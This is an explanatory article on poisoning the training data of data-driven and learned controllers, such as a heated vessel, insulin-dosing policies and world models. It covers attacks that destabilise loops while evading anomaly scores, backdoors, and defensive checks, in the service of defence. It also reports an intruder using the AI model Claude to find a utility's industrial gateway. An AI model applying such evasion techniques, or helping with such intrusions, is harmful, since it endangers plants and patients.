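# Poisoned training data for safety-critical controllers and what checks on the data can and cannot detect

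## Learned controllers and the data they are built from

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical system in the state its operators want. A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees, and the software in an insulin pump tries to keep a patient's blood glucose within a safe range. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers from a mathematical model of the system, but accurate models become harder to obtain as systems grow. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason engineers have turned to designing controllers directly from recorded measurements. In the broad sense, data-driven control covers every method that derives a controller from recorded data, whether or not it builds a model first.

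Someone who can alter those records before the design begins can alter the controller without touching the machine or its software. Data poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting controller serves the attacker. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, explains that machine learning models in general learn their decision logic from data, so control over the data gives control over the logic.

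### Plant, feedback and stability

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is the set of numbers, such as a temperature or a position and a speed, that together with future inputs determines what the plant does next. The input u is whatever the controller can set, such as heater power or motor current, and the output y is what the sensors measure. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a control law as a function that picks the input from the current state. Connecting this function to the plant forms a closed loop with feedback, meaning that the state determines the input and the input changes the next state.

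A small example will serve from here on. Let x(t) be the temperature of a heated vessel at time step t, measured as a deviation from its target, and let u(t) be the heater power relative to its normal setting. The plant obeys

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5u(t) + w(t),

where w(t) is noise, a random disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. If the heater stays at its normal setting, a deviation of 10 degrees shrinks to 9, then 8.1, and after ten steps about 3.5 degrees remain. Now let the controller apply u = −0.8x, lowering the power when the vessel is too hot and raising it when it is too cold. Leaving the noise aside, the next state is 0.9x − 0.4x = 0.5x. The deviation halves at every step, and after ten steps a hundredth of a degree is left. The noise matters less too: the temperature wanders with a standard deviation of about 0.12 degrees, against 0.23 without control.

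A closed loop is stable when disturbances die out. Here that means the closed-loop number (0.5 above) must lie between −1 and 1, which holds for any gain between −3.8 and 0.2. Feedback that is too strong makes the loop unstable. For example, a gain of −4 gives 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the temperature swings from one side of the target to the other, ten percent further each time. A plant with several state variables has matrices A and B in place of 0.9 and 0.5, and a gain matrix K in place of −0.8. Its closed-loop matrix is A + BK, and the loop is stable when the spectral radius of that matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1.

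### Fitting a model by least squares

Suppose the designer does not know the numbers 0.9 and 0.5 and has only records. The oldest of three routes from records to a controller is to estimate the numbers first and then design as if the estimates were exact, an approach that *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (2026) calls certainty equivalence. Four recorded steps are enough to show the calculation:

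| x(t) | u(t) | x(t+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 1.45 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 |

For any candidate pair (a, b), the model predicts a·x(t) + b·u(t), and the difference between the recorded next state and this prediction is the residual. Least squares picks the pair that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Setting the derivatives of that sum to zero gives two equations whose coefficients are sums over the table:

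3.705a − 1.00b = 2.8175
−1.00a + 4.00b = 1.15

The coefficient 3.705 is the sum of the squared states, 4.00 is the sum of the squared inputs, and −1.00 is the sum of the products of state and input. The right-hand sides are the sum of the products of next state and state, and the sum of the products of next state and input. The solution is a = 0.899 and b = 0.512, close to the true values even though noise disturbed every row. A designer who wants a closed-loop coefficient of 0.5 computes a gain of (0.5 − 0.899)/0.512 = −0.78, which gives 0.51 on the real plant.

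More records reduce the error. With 200 steps and random inputs of standard deviation 1, the standard experiment for this example, both estimates typically land within 0.015 of the true values. But if the records led the designer to believe that b was 0.1 instead of 0.5, the calculation would return a gain of −4. The designer would expect a closed loop of 0.5, but the real system would show the growing swings described above.

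All this requires inputs that vary enough to reveal the dynamics, a property known as persistent excitation. If the only records come from the vessel in normal production, under the controller u = −0.8x, every recorded input is −0.8 times the recorded state, and every next state is half the last one, apart from noise. The true pair (0.9, 0.5) fits these records, but so do (0.5, 0), a plant whose heater does nothing, and (1.3, 1.0), a plant that is unstable without control. Any pair (a, b) with a − 0.8b = 0.5 fits equally well, and no amount of such data can distinguish them.

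Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, states the requirement as a rank condition: when the recorded states and inputs are stacked into a matrix with a column for each time step, no row may be a linear combination of the others. If the plant is noise-free, the input alone can guarantee this. The test uses a second matrix, whose first row is the input sequence and whose later rows each shift that sequence by one more step. For a plant with a single input, this matrix has one more row than the plant has state variables. The experiment meets the condition if no row of this matrix is a linear combination of the others. The vessel needs two rows, and the inputs 1, −1, −1, 1 pass. In practice designers add randomness because an independent random input with zero mean is persistently exciting, as *Model-Free Dynamic Mode Adaptive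 Control for Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows for linear systems.

The condition concerns how informative the data are, not whether they are genuine. Russo's analysis assumes that the poisoned records also satisfy it.

### Designing without a fitted model

The second route skips the estimates. In one noise-free record of the vessel, state 1 with input 0 led to a next state of 0.9. In another, state 0 with input 1 led to 0.5. Adding −0.8 times the second record to the first gives a combined record with state 1, input −0.8 and next state 0.5. This is how the closed loop behaves under u = −0.8x, and the designer has found it without writing down a model. Direct methods search for weights that make the combined next state small enough for the loop to be stable, then take the gain from the combined input.

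The theory behind this comes from a 2005 result by Jan Willems and colleagues. As Sivaranjani and colleagues explain, one sufficiently rich record of a linear plant allows a designer to check whether any shorter sequence of inputs and outputs could have come from the same plant. For the vessel, a record of 21 well-chosen steps is enough to check any ten-step sequence. Data-enabled predictive control is one of the methods based on this theory. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) set out to make it resistant to poisoning.

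The direct route saves work, but Digge and colleagues point out that it gives up a fitted model that engineers could check for problems. An engineer who knows that the heater is strong will question an estimate of b = 0.1, but will find it harder to spot an error in a list of weights on old records. The two routes differ less than this suggests because, as Russo notes, the least-squares estimate also appears in the formulas of direct methods.

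The third route is to use a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is unacceptable when an error is an overdose of insulin. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains only on stored records. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (Deng, Arao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The state is a patient's five most recent glucose values, and the action is the rate of insulin infusion. The reward falls with the squared distance from a target of 120 mg/dl and drops to −10 when glucose is outside 80 to 180 mg/dl. The network that maps glucose values to doses is called the policy, and it corresponds to the gain −0.8.

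A policy trained offline may meet situations that its training records never contained. Deng and colleagues therefore used two algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded actions. This makes the learned behaviour safer if the records are sound, but it also makes the policy follow poisoned records more closely.

A variant of the third route trains a network, called a world model, to predict the next state. The controller plans by using the network to predict the results of possible actions. The world model serves the same purpose as the pair (0.9, 0.5), but with perhaps millions of weights instead of two numbers.

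### Where learned controllers are in use

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, reinforcement-learning agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), the automation company that built the agents, reported that the unit used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the absorbing chemical) and needed markedly less manual intervention, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. The company trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system so that that system's safety functions still applied.

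In November 2026, Evonik described a more cautious arrangement at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios recommend settings for chemical separation, and a human operator makes the final decision. Evonik simulated so many scenarios because historical operating data capture only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, a limitation that bears on the excitation problem.

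Insulin dosing depends more directly on records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a dosing policy trained offline on data from 5,228 patients. The policy's estimated results were better than those of clinicians in both the original hospital data and an outside dataset. In a computational study, Deng and colleagues used seven weeks of data from each of six people with type 1 diabetes and trained policies for two of them. Neural controllers have also dosed people. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that six adults used a small network in place of the standard dosing algorithm for a week. They spent about 68 percent of the time in the target glucose range without announcing their meals.

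Some of these systems are more exposed than others to tampering with old records. The policy for surgical patients was trained entirely on such records. Evonik's network was trained in a simulation, so an attacker would have to act through the simulation's physics, which engineers wrote down and then validated against real operating data. A false record could mislead that validation, but the network would not be trained on it directly.

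### The path from sensor to training set

A measurement passes through many stages before it is used to train a controller. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes the usual layers of an industrial site. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom. Above them are local controllers, then the supervisory systems that operators watch, then site-wide systems including the historian, a database of past measurements. The company's business network is at the top. Training data may come from any layer, and each stage it passes through has its own weak point.

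| Stage | What handles the data | How a record can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometers, flow meters, glucose monitors | Interference with the device or its calibration |
| Channel | Local controllers, supervisory system, network links | Someone rewrites values on the way to storage |
| Storage | Historian, vendor's cloud, shared archive | Anyone with write access edits past values |
| Training | Cleaning scripts, prepared files, reward calculations | Someone changes the script or the file it produces |

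Digge and colleagues assume that an attacker could replace the true states during recording, transmission or storage. They don't consider changes to the recorded inputs, because the designer chose those inputs and would more easily notice a change. Shinohara and colleagues assume that some of the stored outputs are protected and that an attacker can reach the rest. This is closer to conditions at a working site, where one instrument may log to a locked-down server and another to a shared drive.

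Stored data deserve particular suspicion because attackers have longer to alter them. An attack on a channel has to happen while the measurement is in transit, but a historian may keep values for years before anyone trains on them. CISA asks operators to know where their training data are stored, who can view or modify them, and how vendors access them, especially through remote, cloud or offshore connections. NSA recommends digital signatures on every revision and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, so it does not reveal values that were already false when they reached storage.

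The last stage, processing the raw measurements for training, is routine and therefore easy to overlook. Deng and colleagues filled gaps in the heart-rate data by drawing straight lines between neighbouring values, smoothed every series with a rolling window and reduced the result to one value an hour. They also had to assume how fast the pumps released each dose, because the dataset did not record it. Each step is legitimate, but each produces a new file that the signature on the original does not cover. The NSA recommends storing every lasting change as a new entry with its own documentation. Reward values need the same care, because a policy trained on true glucose readings but false rewards will still learn the wrong doses.

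### Poisoning, backdoors, live attacks and faults

Poisoning takes place before the controller exists. The attacker changes records that the designer then unknowingly uses to build the controller. The harm comes later, when the controller runs as designed on a plant that nobody has tampered with. Russo distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which only degrades performance, from targeted poisoning, in which the attacker pursues a goal such as an unstable closed loop or a high energy bill.

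Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an unusual pattern in the sensor readings. Without the trigger the controller performs well, so it can pass an acceptance test on the plant. A neural policy with thousands of weights can contain a backdoor, but the vessel's controller cannot, because the single number −0.8 fixes its response to every temperature.

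In an attack on live signals, the attacker falsifies sensor readings or actuator commands while the controller is running, and the controller itself may be sound. Most earlier research on control system security dealt with this case, and its detectors typically compare live measurements with a trusted model. These detectors become unreliable if the model was built from poisoned records. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise lists data poisoning separately from evasion, which means feeding hostile inputs to a finished model. In a plant that retrains its controller, an attack on live signals can also poison the training data, because the falsified readings are stored in the historian and later used for retraining.

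Sensors also fail without an attacker. They drift, stick at one value, drop out or read too high. Such a fault can spoil a controller as badly as an attack can, but nobody has designed it to pass a check, and it often affects live readings in the same way as recorded ones, which tampering with the records does not. Suppose the vessel's thermometer always reads 10 percent too high. Least squares on its records gives 0.9 and 0.55, so the designer chooses a gain of −0.4/0.55, about −0.73. In operation the thermometer still reads 10 percent too high, which cancels the error in the gain. The heater receives −0.8 times the true temperature, and the closed loop is 0.5, as intended. If someone instead scaled up the stored readings by 10 percent and left the thermometer alone, the gain of −0.73 would act on true temperatures and the closed loop would be 0.54. That error is harmless, but a larger alteration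 would cause a larger one. A fault that begins after the recording creates the same kind of mismatch, so a discrepancy between old records and live readings calls for an investigation but does not by itself prove an attack.

### What a statistical test reports

Most checks on data compute an anomaly score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. For the vessel, a simple score is the average squared residual of the fitted model. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, this score should be near 0.01. With 200 records, it varies by chance by about a tenth of its value from one clean dataset to the next, so some clean datasets will exceed any threshold.

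The false-alarm rate, also called the significance level, is the share of clean datasets that score at or above the threshold. A threshold of 0.0117 gives a rate of 5 percent on the vessel's data. The p-value of a single dataset is the share of clean datasets that would score at least as high as it does. False alarms accumulate across tests, so ten independent tests at 5 percent each will raise at least one alarm on 40 percent of clean datasets.

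Power is the share of poisoned datasets that trigger the alarm, and it depends on how the attacker altered the data. If an alteration adds random error that raises the variance of the residuals by a fifth, the 5 percent test catches it 58 percent of the time. A stricter threshold of 0.0125 lowers the false alarm rate to 1 percent but also lowers power to 33 percent. A report that a dataset "passed" therefore means little unless the reader knows the threshold and the kind of alteration the test was likely to catch.

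The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots power against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For the alteration just described, the area is about 0.90, even though the power at the strict threshold is only 33 percent. The area averages over all thresholds, including ones with more false alarms than any plant would tolerate, so anyone vetting data should ask for the power at the false-alarm rate actually in use.

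If an alteration changes the estimates of a and b but leaves the average squared residual with the same distribution as in clean data, the 5 percent test will flag 5 percent of the altered datasets, the same share as for clean ones. The test's ROC-AUC is then 0.5, and collecting more records will not raise it as long as the two distributions stay the same.

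## How attacks on controllers differ from attacks on classifiers

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Much of what researchers know about poisoned data comes from classifiers, and people who vet control data will want to reuse the methods developed for them. Russo points out that these methods generally assume independent training examples, but the records of a plant are not independent. Not all of the other differences favour the attacker.

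### Records that follow one another

Unlike a set of photographs, the vessel's temperature readings can't be shuffled without ruining them, because each reading is both the result of one step and the start of the next. In the table of four recorded steps, 1.45 appears as the next state in the first row and as the current state in the second. Suppose an intruder raises it by 0.4. If only one of the two entries changes, the rows no longer match, and anyone who compares them can find the alteration. If both change, the altered reading is 0.45 degrees above the value predicted by the plant's equation, and the following reading is 0.415 degrees below its predicted value. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so anyone who knows the equation will notice both errors. To remove the second error, the intruder would have to raise the next reading by 0.36, the one after by 0.324 and so on,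 so that the alteration fades like a real disturbance.

This favours the defender if the data stay in sequence. Digge and colleagues note that their simplest attack does not produce one consistent sequence, but would still work on data stored as separate one-step transitions. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes two versions of an attack on world models. One replaces only the recorded next state, while the other also changes that value where it reappears as the current state of the next transition. A designer should therefore keep the original time series and build the tables from it, rather than accept a file of separate transitions.

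A consistent sequence could still come from a different plant. Digge and colleagues prove that, for any controllable linear plant and a sufficiently exciting experiment, there is a consistent false record such that every controller that stabilises the plant it describes makes the real one unstable. For the vessel, such a record would show the temperature moving further and further from its target while the heater stays at its normal setting. An engineer who knows that the vessel settles by itself would reject the record, but a program that checks only for consistency would accept it.

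The links between records also make cleaning harder. A classifier's owner can delete a suspicious photograph and train on the rest, but deleting one temperature from a controller's data removes two transitions, the one that ends at that reading and the one that starts from it. Russo adds that most techniques for recovering a linear model from corrupted data do not apply directly to control, because of the plant's dynamics.

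### Measurements without labels

A person can see that a picture of a cat has been mislabeled as a dog, but not that a temperature recorded as 0.75 should have been 0.80. Control data have no labels to inspect, and because the values are continuous, an attacker can spread small changes over the whole record instead of making a few conspicuous ones.

In the standard 200-step experiment on the vessel, an attacker can make the heater look 6 percent stronger than it is (b = 0.53 instead of 0.5) by changing a typical reading by about 0.07 degrees. This is less than the noise, so the changes may be hard to see. The resulting shift in the estimate would do no harm in itself, but it is about four times the usual estimation error, too large to be an accident of sampling.

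The lack of labels also makes attacks harder to plan. Russo and Proutiere (2021) observe in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* that someone attacking a classifier can simply maximise the probability of a wrong answer. A controller produces no answers that can be marked right or wrong, so the attacker must choose another measure of damage. The data also consist of linked inputs and outputs, and the most damaging change to one can depend on the other. This makes attacks harder to compute, but later work largely overcame the difficulty, so defenders can't rely on it much.

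### Actions that shape the next measurement

When a classifier misreads one photograph, the next photograph is unaffected, but a controller that sets the heater wrongly changes the next temperature it reads and acts on. Whether the resulting error stays small depends on the loop. Suppose the controller sets the heater 0.1 too high at every step. Under u = −0.8x, each mistake raises the temperature by 0.05 degrees and half of that is gone one step later, so the total error levels off at 0.1 degrees. In a loop that multiplies the temperature error by −1.1 at each step, the error from the first mistake alone grows to nearly 6 degrees in size within 50 steps.

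Researchers call such growth compounding error and have studied it mostly in policies that imitate an expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) defines it by comparing the policy's error on the situations the expert recorded with its error along the path the policy itself produces. The second error can be far larger, because a small mistake takes the plant to states the expert never visited.

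*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound even when the plant is stable. For some families of tasks with a smooth, stable plant and expert, any simple, smooth policy has an error in operation that exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. When a program chooses among discrete tokens, such as words, the growth is at most polynomial. The theorem concerns worst cases and honest data, so it does not predict what a given poisoned policy will do, but it does mean that a small error on recorded data is weak evidence of safety. World models have a similar weakness because the effects of altered next states also compound when a planner predicts many steps ahead, as Hu and colleagues note.

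Compounding errors help the attacker in control loops that damp disturbances weakly or not at all. In a well-damped loop, feedback damps out many small errors, whatever their source.

### Harm that prediction accuracy does not show

Accuracy on fresh examples is a fairly direct measure of how well a classifier will do its job, at least when there is no hidden trigger. The equivalent test for a controller is predicting the next state on held-out records, but a model can score perfectly on this test and still be disastrous when used for control.

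A model with a = 0.58 and b = 0.1 is one of many that fit the vessel's production records exactly as well as the true pair. Suppose a designer uses this model to return the temperature to its target in a single step, which requires a closed loop of 0. The gain is then −0.58/0.1 = −5.8. On the real vessel this gives 0.9 − 2.9 = −2, so every deviation doubles in size at each step. Testing the model on held-out records from the same production run would not have revealed the problem.

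Harm to a controller also has a threshold. Let the designer again aim for a closed loop of 0, this time with a correct estimate of a, so that the gain is −0.9 divided by the estimated input effect. The true input effect is 0.5. If poisoned data make it look smaller, the designer compensates with a stronger gain:

| Estimated input effect | Gain | Real closed loop | A deviation of 1 degree after ten steps |
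|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −2.25 | −0.225 | practically 0 |
| 0.30 | −3.00 | −0.60 | 0.006 degrees |
| 0.25 | −3.60 | −0.90 | 0.35 degrees |
| 0.20 | −4.50 | −1.35 | 20 degrees |

Halving the apparent strength of the heater leaves a poor controller, one that swings from side to side and settles no faster than the vessel would without control. But it is stable. The limit lies at an estimate of about 0.237, and a slightly larger alteration turns a nuisance into a runaway. (In reality the heater would reach its maximum power before the swings grew without limit, but the vessel would still not settle.)

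A classifier usually degrades more smoothly than a controller. As the share of false labels rises, its error rate might go from 2 percent to 3 and then to 5, but it doesn't begin to amplify its own mistakes at any error rate.

An attacker doesn't have to ruin the model, only to push the loop past the threshold. Errors too small to do that cause little harm, and a less ambitious design tolerates larger errors. For example, a designer who aims for a closed loop of 0.5 and is misled into the same estimate of 0.2 chooses a gain of −2. The real loop is then −0.1, which is safe. The vessel is also a fairly hard target. To make the true value of 0.5 look like 0.2 in the standard experiment, an intruder would have to move a typical reading by about 0.7 degrees, when the true temperature varies by only about 1.2. Other plants and design methods can be far more sensitive.

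### The first demonstrations

Russo and Proutiere knew of no earlier analysis of poisoning against data-driven control when they published theirs in 2021. Their main target was virtual reference feedback tuning. The designer specifies how the plant should respond to commands, and the method picks the controller settings that would best explain the recorded inputs if the plant had responded that way. They simulated a flexible transmission, which is a standard test plant, and collected 512 data points in each of two experiments. The input was a single rectangular pulse in one experiment and random in the other. They designed the attack to make the settings fit the clean data as badly as possible, within a limit on the total size of the changes to the data.

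With random inputs, changes of up to 20 percent to the inputs and 5.7 percent to the outputs made 88.9 percent of 512 simulated loops unstable. Random noise as large as the largest input change barely affected performance. In the pulse experiment, with the same limit on input changes, raising the limit on output changes from 1 percent to 5.7 percent unexpectedly reduced the share of unstable loops from 47.1 percent to 1.56 percent. Russo and Proutiere found no clear relation there between instability and the fitting error, which suggests, as the vessel example did, that a measure of fit is a poor guide to how the loop will behave.

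When Russo and Proutiere's attack left the inputs alone, at most 0.2 percent of loops became unstable, so they recommended strict integrity checks on the inputs. But their attack was designed to produce a bad fit, not instability, and Digge and colleagues have since shown that altering the states alone is enough to destabilize a loop. Russo and Proutiere's theory also suggests that richer inputs make the controller's settings harder to shift. Yet at the larger alterations, the random inputs led to more unstable loops than the pulse did, so richer inputs do not protect against poisoning.

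Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, tested the attack on a more realistic plant, a detailed simulation of one apartment in the KTH Live-In Lab in Stockholm. The controller adjusted the ventilation to hold the living room at 21 degrees. Subtle changes to its training data significantly worsened its performance. The results on clean data are just as useful to someone vetting a controller, because they show that a badly planned experiment can also produce a bad controller. When the experiment used 100 readings and random commands that often hit the limits of the ventilation, only 84 percent of the controllers were good. With 1,000 readings, all of them were.

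### Small changes in the worst direction

These early attacks targeted the quality of the fit. *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control* (Sasahara, 2025; published in *Automatica* in 2026) describes attacks that target the spectral radius directly. In the main scenario, the attacker knows the plant, the clean data and the design method, and may change inputs and states by a small fraction of the largest value in each table. Sasahara simulated six plants: a motor, a vehicle suspension, an inverted pendulum, the pitch of an aircraft, a ball on a beam, and three connected tanks.

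In the most striking case, the tanks are stable without a controller, with a spectral radius of 0.97. The controller designed from clean data reduced this to 0.0012, so disturbances vanished almost at once. After the data was changed by at most 0.5 percent, which Sasahara judged hard to spot by eye, the new controller raised the spectral radius to 1.0016, making the tanks unstable. Across the six plants, random noise had to be about 10 to 100 times larger than the attack's changes to destabilise the loop equally often.

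The attack on the tanks needed much smaller changes than the attack on the vessel, partly because the design method searches for weights on old records. The record of the tanks had only twelve steps and no noise. With three states and three inputs, six conditions restrict each set of twelve weights, so many different sets describe the same state and input. These sets all lead to the same next state on clean records, but they give different next states on altered records, and the search can settle on a set that makes the loop look better than it is. Sasahara's attack also treats the current and next states as separate tables, so it can change the two copies of a reading by different amounts. Building both tables from one time series would prevent this, and the attack might then need larger changes.

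Regularisation, the first of Sasahara's two defences, addresses the surplus of weights by penalising departures from the weights least squares would use. With a strong enough penalty, the direct method gives the same controller as fitting a model first. In 20 trials per plant, stronger regularisation cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to 30 percent for the motor and the tanks, to 5 percent for the pendulum and the ball, and to zero for the suspension and the aircraft. Control performance stayed the same or improved. These results are encouraging, but zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14 percent.

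Regularisation does not stop larger changes. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on the suspension with a far heavier penalty than in the earlier trials. Changes of at most 1 percent still raised the spectral radius from 0.924 to 1.143, while random noise with more than ten times the total size left it at 0.948. A designer who tests robustness by adding random noise to the data will therefore badly underestimate the effect of a deliberate change.

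Sasahara's other defence guarantees stability against every change up to a chosen size. For changes of up to 0.1 percent, however, the design problem had a solution for only one of the six plants, the ball on the beam, and the control cost there was nearly three times the optimum. For changes of up to 1 percent, it had no solution for any of the six.

### A threat-model checklist

A threat model states what an attacker can do, knows and wants. The published attacks differ widely on all three:

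| Study | What the attacker changes | Where | What the attacker knows | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Proutiere | Inputs and outputs | During the experiment or afterwards | Data and design method, not the plant | A bad fit |
| Sasahara | Inputs and states | In transit or on a data logger | Plant and design method, with or without the exact data | Instability |
| Digge and colleagues | States | Recording, transmission or storage | The data, not the plant or design method | Instability |
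| Tsuboi and colleagues | States | In transit, reading by reading | Plant, design method and the defender's test | Instability without a higher test score |
| Hu and colleagues | Next states in a limited share of records | Logging path, aggregation service or insider access | The network and its training, in full or in part | Low reward over time |

A check that works against one row of this table may fail against another. Before choosing any test, the person vetting a dataset should answer four questions in writing:

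- Which fields can someone write? List inputs, states or outputs, and rewards separately, and include any copies made for training. If the designer holds an independent copy of the inputs, a direct comparison will settle whether anyone changed them. The measurements rarely have such a copy.
- Can the change happen in transit, in storage or both? Someone in the channel must alter each reading before seeing the later ones. Tsuboi and colleagues can guarantee that their transformation leaves the test score unchanged on such unseen data, but not that it will do the intended damage. Someone with access to the archive can study the complete record first and revise it at leisure.
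- What does the attacker know? In Sasahara's trials, attackers who knew the plant but not the exact data needed changes 10 to 100 times larger, so it is worth restricting who can read the training data. Keeping the design method secret is a weaker protection, since the attack by Digge and colleagues does not depend on it.
- What does the attacker want? Instability is the most dramatic aim, but a controller poisoned to run up the energy bill can be perfectly stable, and a test that looks only for instability will pass it.

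Suppose that the vessel's temperatures are stored in a historian that any engineering account can edit, while the heater commands also exist in a locked log. A cautious analyst would assume that an attacker can read the whole record and then rewrite the stored temperatures, but not the commands, to cause either a runaway or a high energy bill. If the plant's drawings are on the same network, the analyst should assume that the attacker also knows the plant.

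## Deciding what counts as a stealthy attack

An intruder who alters the vessel's stored temperatures gains nothing if someone rejects the file before it is used to design the controller. Studies of poisoning therefore usually require an attack to be stealthy, but they define the word differently, so an attack that is stealthy under one definition can be obvious under another.

### Why an alarm matters

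In research on live attacks, an alarm usually ends the attack. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) assumes that a controller aware of an intruder can switch to a safer mode. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) lets the controller halt the plant. An alarm about stored data is even easier to act on, because the designer can repeat the experiment or keep the old controller for another month.

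The data check is often the last chance to catch false records before the controller runs physical equipment, because later design steps reuse the same records. In simulations by Digge and colleagues, the design program classified an unstable loop as stable because it tested the loop against the plant described by the false records. A designer who relied on that result would have had no reason to recheck the data.

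The controller's gain also stays in the device for years, perhaps long after the training records are archived or deleted. By then the intruder may be gone, and a monitor that looks for live tampering will find nothing. The training records are worth keeping for as long as the controller runs, so that someone can recheck them.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of poisoned training data harming a deployed controller. The known attacks on industrial plants were more direct. Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks* describes a case in Australia in 2000, in which a man remotely operated sewage valves and released more than 250,000 gallons of raw sewage. *Everyone Needs AIR* (Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras, 2025) recounts how intruders stole credentials at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened 30 breakers in December 2015.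 Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who used the AI model Claude to identify a utility's industrial gateway, though the password guessing that followed failed.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A poisoned controller would look much like a badly tuned one, and an investigator would need the training records to tell them apart. For now, though, the case for checking data rests on simulations and on the access that intruders have already gained.

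### Four definitions

| Meaning of "stealthy" | Condition | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | Altered values stay within a set distance of the true ones | The true values |
| Unchanged score | A named anomaly score is the same before and after the change | The score's exact definition |
| Bounded statistical distance | No test can separate altered from clean data by more than a set amount | The probability distribution of clean data |
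| Identical distribution | Altered data follow exactly the same distribution as clean data | The probability distribution of clean data |

The size of the change is the easiest of these to calculate in a simulation, where the researcher has both the original and the altered data. A designer vetting a real dataset has only one version and, as Tsuboi and colleagues point out, cannot measure how far the data have moved from their original values.

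The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether a check will detect it. All the temperatures in the four-step table are multiples of 0.05. If the thermometer reports in steps of 0.05, it cannot have produced a value of 0.76. A check for multiples of 0.05 would therefore catch a change from 0.75 to 0.76, even though the change is only a hundredth of a degree.

A huge change can also go unnoticed. If someone reverses the sign of every temperature in the standard 200-step experiment, so that 1.45 becomes −1.45, each reading moves by twice its size. The sequence is still consistent, the temperatures vary as widely as before, and least squares leaves residuals of exactly the same size. But the estimated heater effect is now −0.5 instead of 0.5. A designer who wants a closed loop of 0.5 therefore chooses a gain of +0.8. The real loop is then 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so the temperature runs away, and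 no check of the residuals would have predicted it.

In a less artificial comparison, Tsuboi and colleagues ran two attacks that altered the data by comparable amounts. An earlier method raised the anomaly score to about 22,000 and the spectral radius to 1.234. Their own method left the score at practically zero and raised the spectral radius to 2.674, so the score missed the more damaging attack. A limit on the size of the alteration is still useful for designing controllers that tolerate errors up to that limit, but it doesn't show whether a check would raise an alarm.

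### Leaving a named score unchanged

Tsuboi and colleagues therefore define stealth relative to one score. To compute it for the vessel, the defender takes a candidate pair (a, b), divides the square of each residual by the noise variance and adds up the results. The score is the smallest total over all pairs consistent with the designer's prior knowledge. With several state variables, the defender replaces the division with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a residual relative to the size and correlation of the noise in each direction.

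An attack is stealthy in this sense if it leaves the score unchanged for every possible record, not just the one collected. This requirement suits an attacker in the sensor channel, who cannot see future readings. Reversing the vessel's temperatures meets the requirement if the designer has no prior knowledge of b. Plants with several state variables allow a family of such changes.

The definition is precise, but it covers only one score. Tsuboi and colleagues penalised large alterations in their method because another mechanism might detect them. A "stealthy" attack in such a study is one that a particular test misses, and a different kind of test may still detect it. The condition is also stricter than an attacker needs, because an alteration can change the score without triggering the alarm. On the vessel, an alteration that raises the average squared residual from 0.0098 to 0.0105 stays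 below the alarm threshold of 0.0117.

### Statistical distance and the number of records

To cover every possible test at once, researchers compare probability distributions. Let Q be the distribution of clean data and P the distribution of altered data. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(P‖Q) = the average, over data drawn from P, of ln(P/Q).

The ratio P/Q is how many times more probable a given dataset is if someone has altered it than if nobody has. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when we use natural logarithms. The divergences of independent samples add, so a hundred samples provide a hundred times as much evidence as one.

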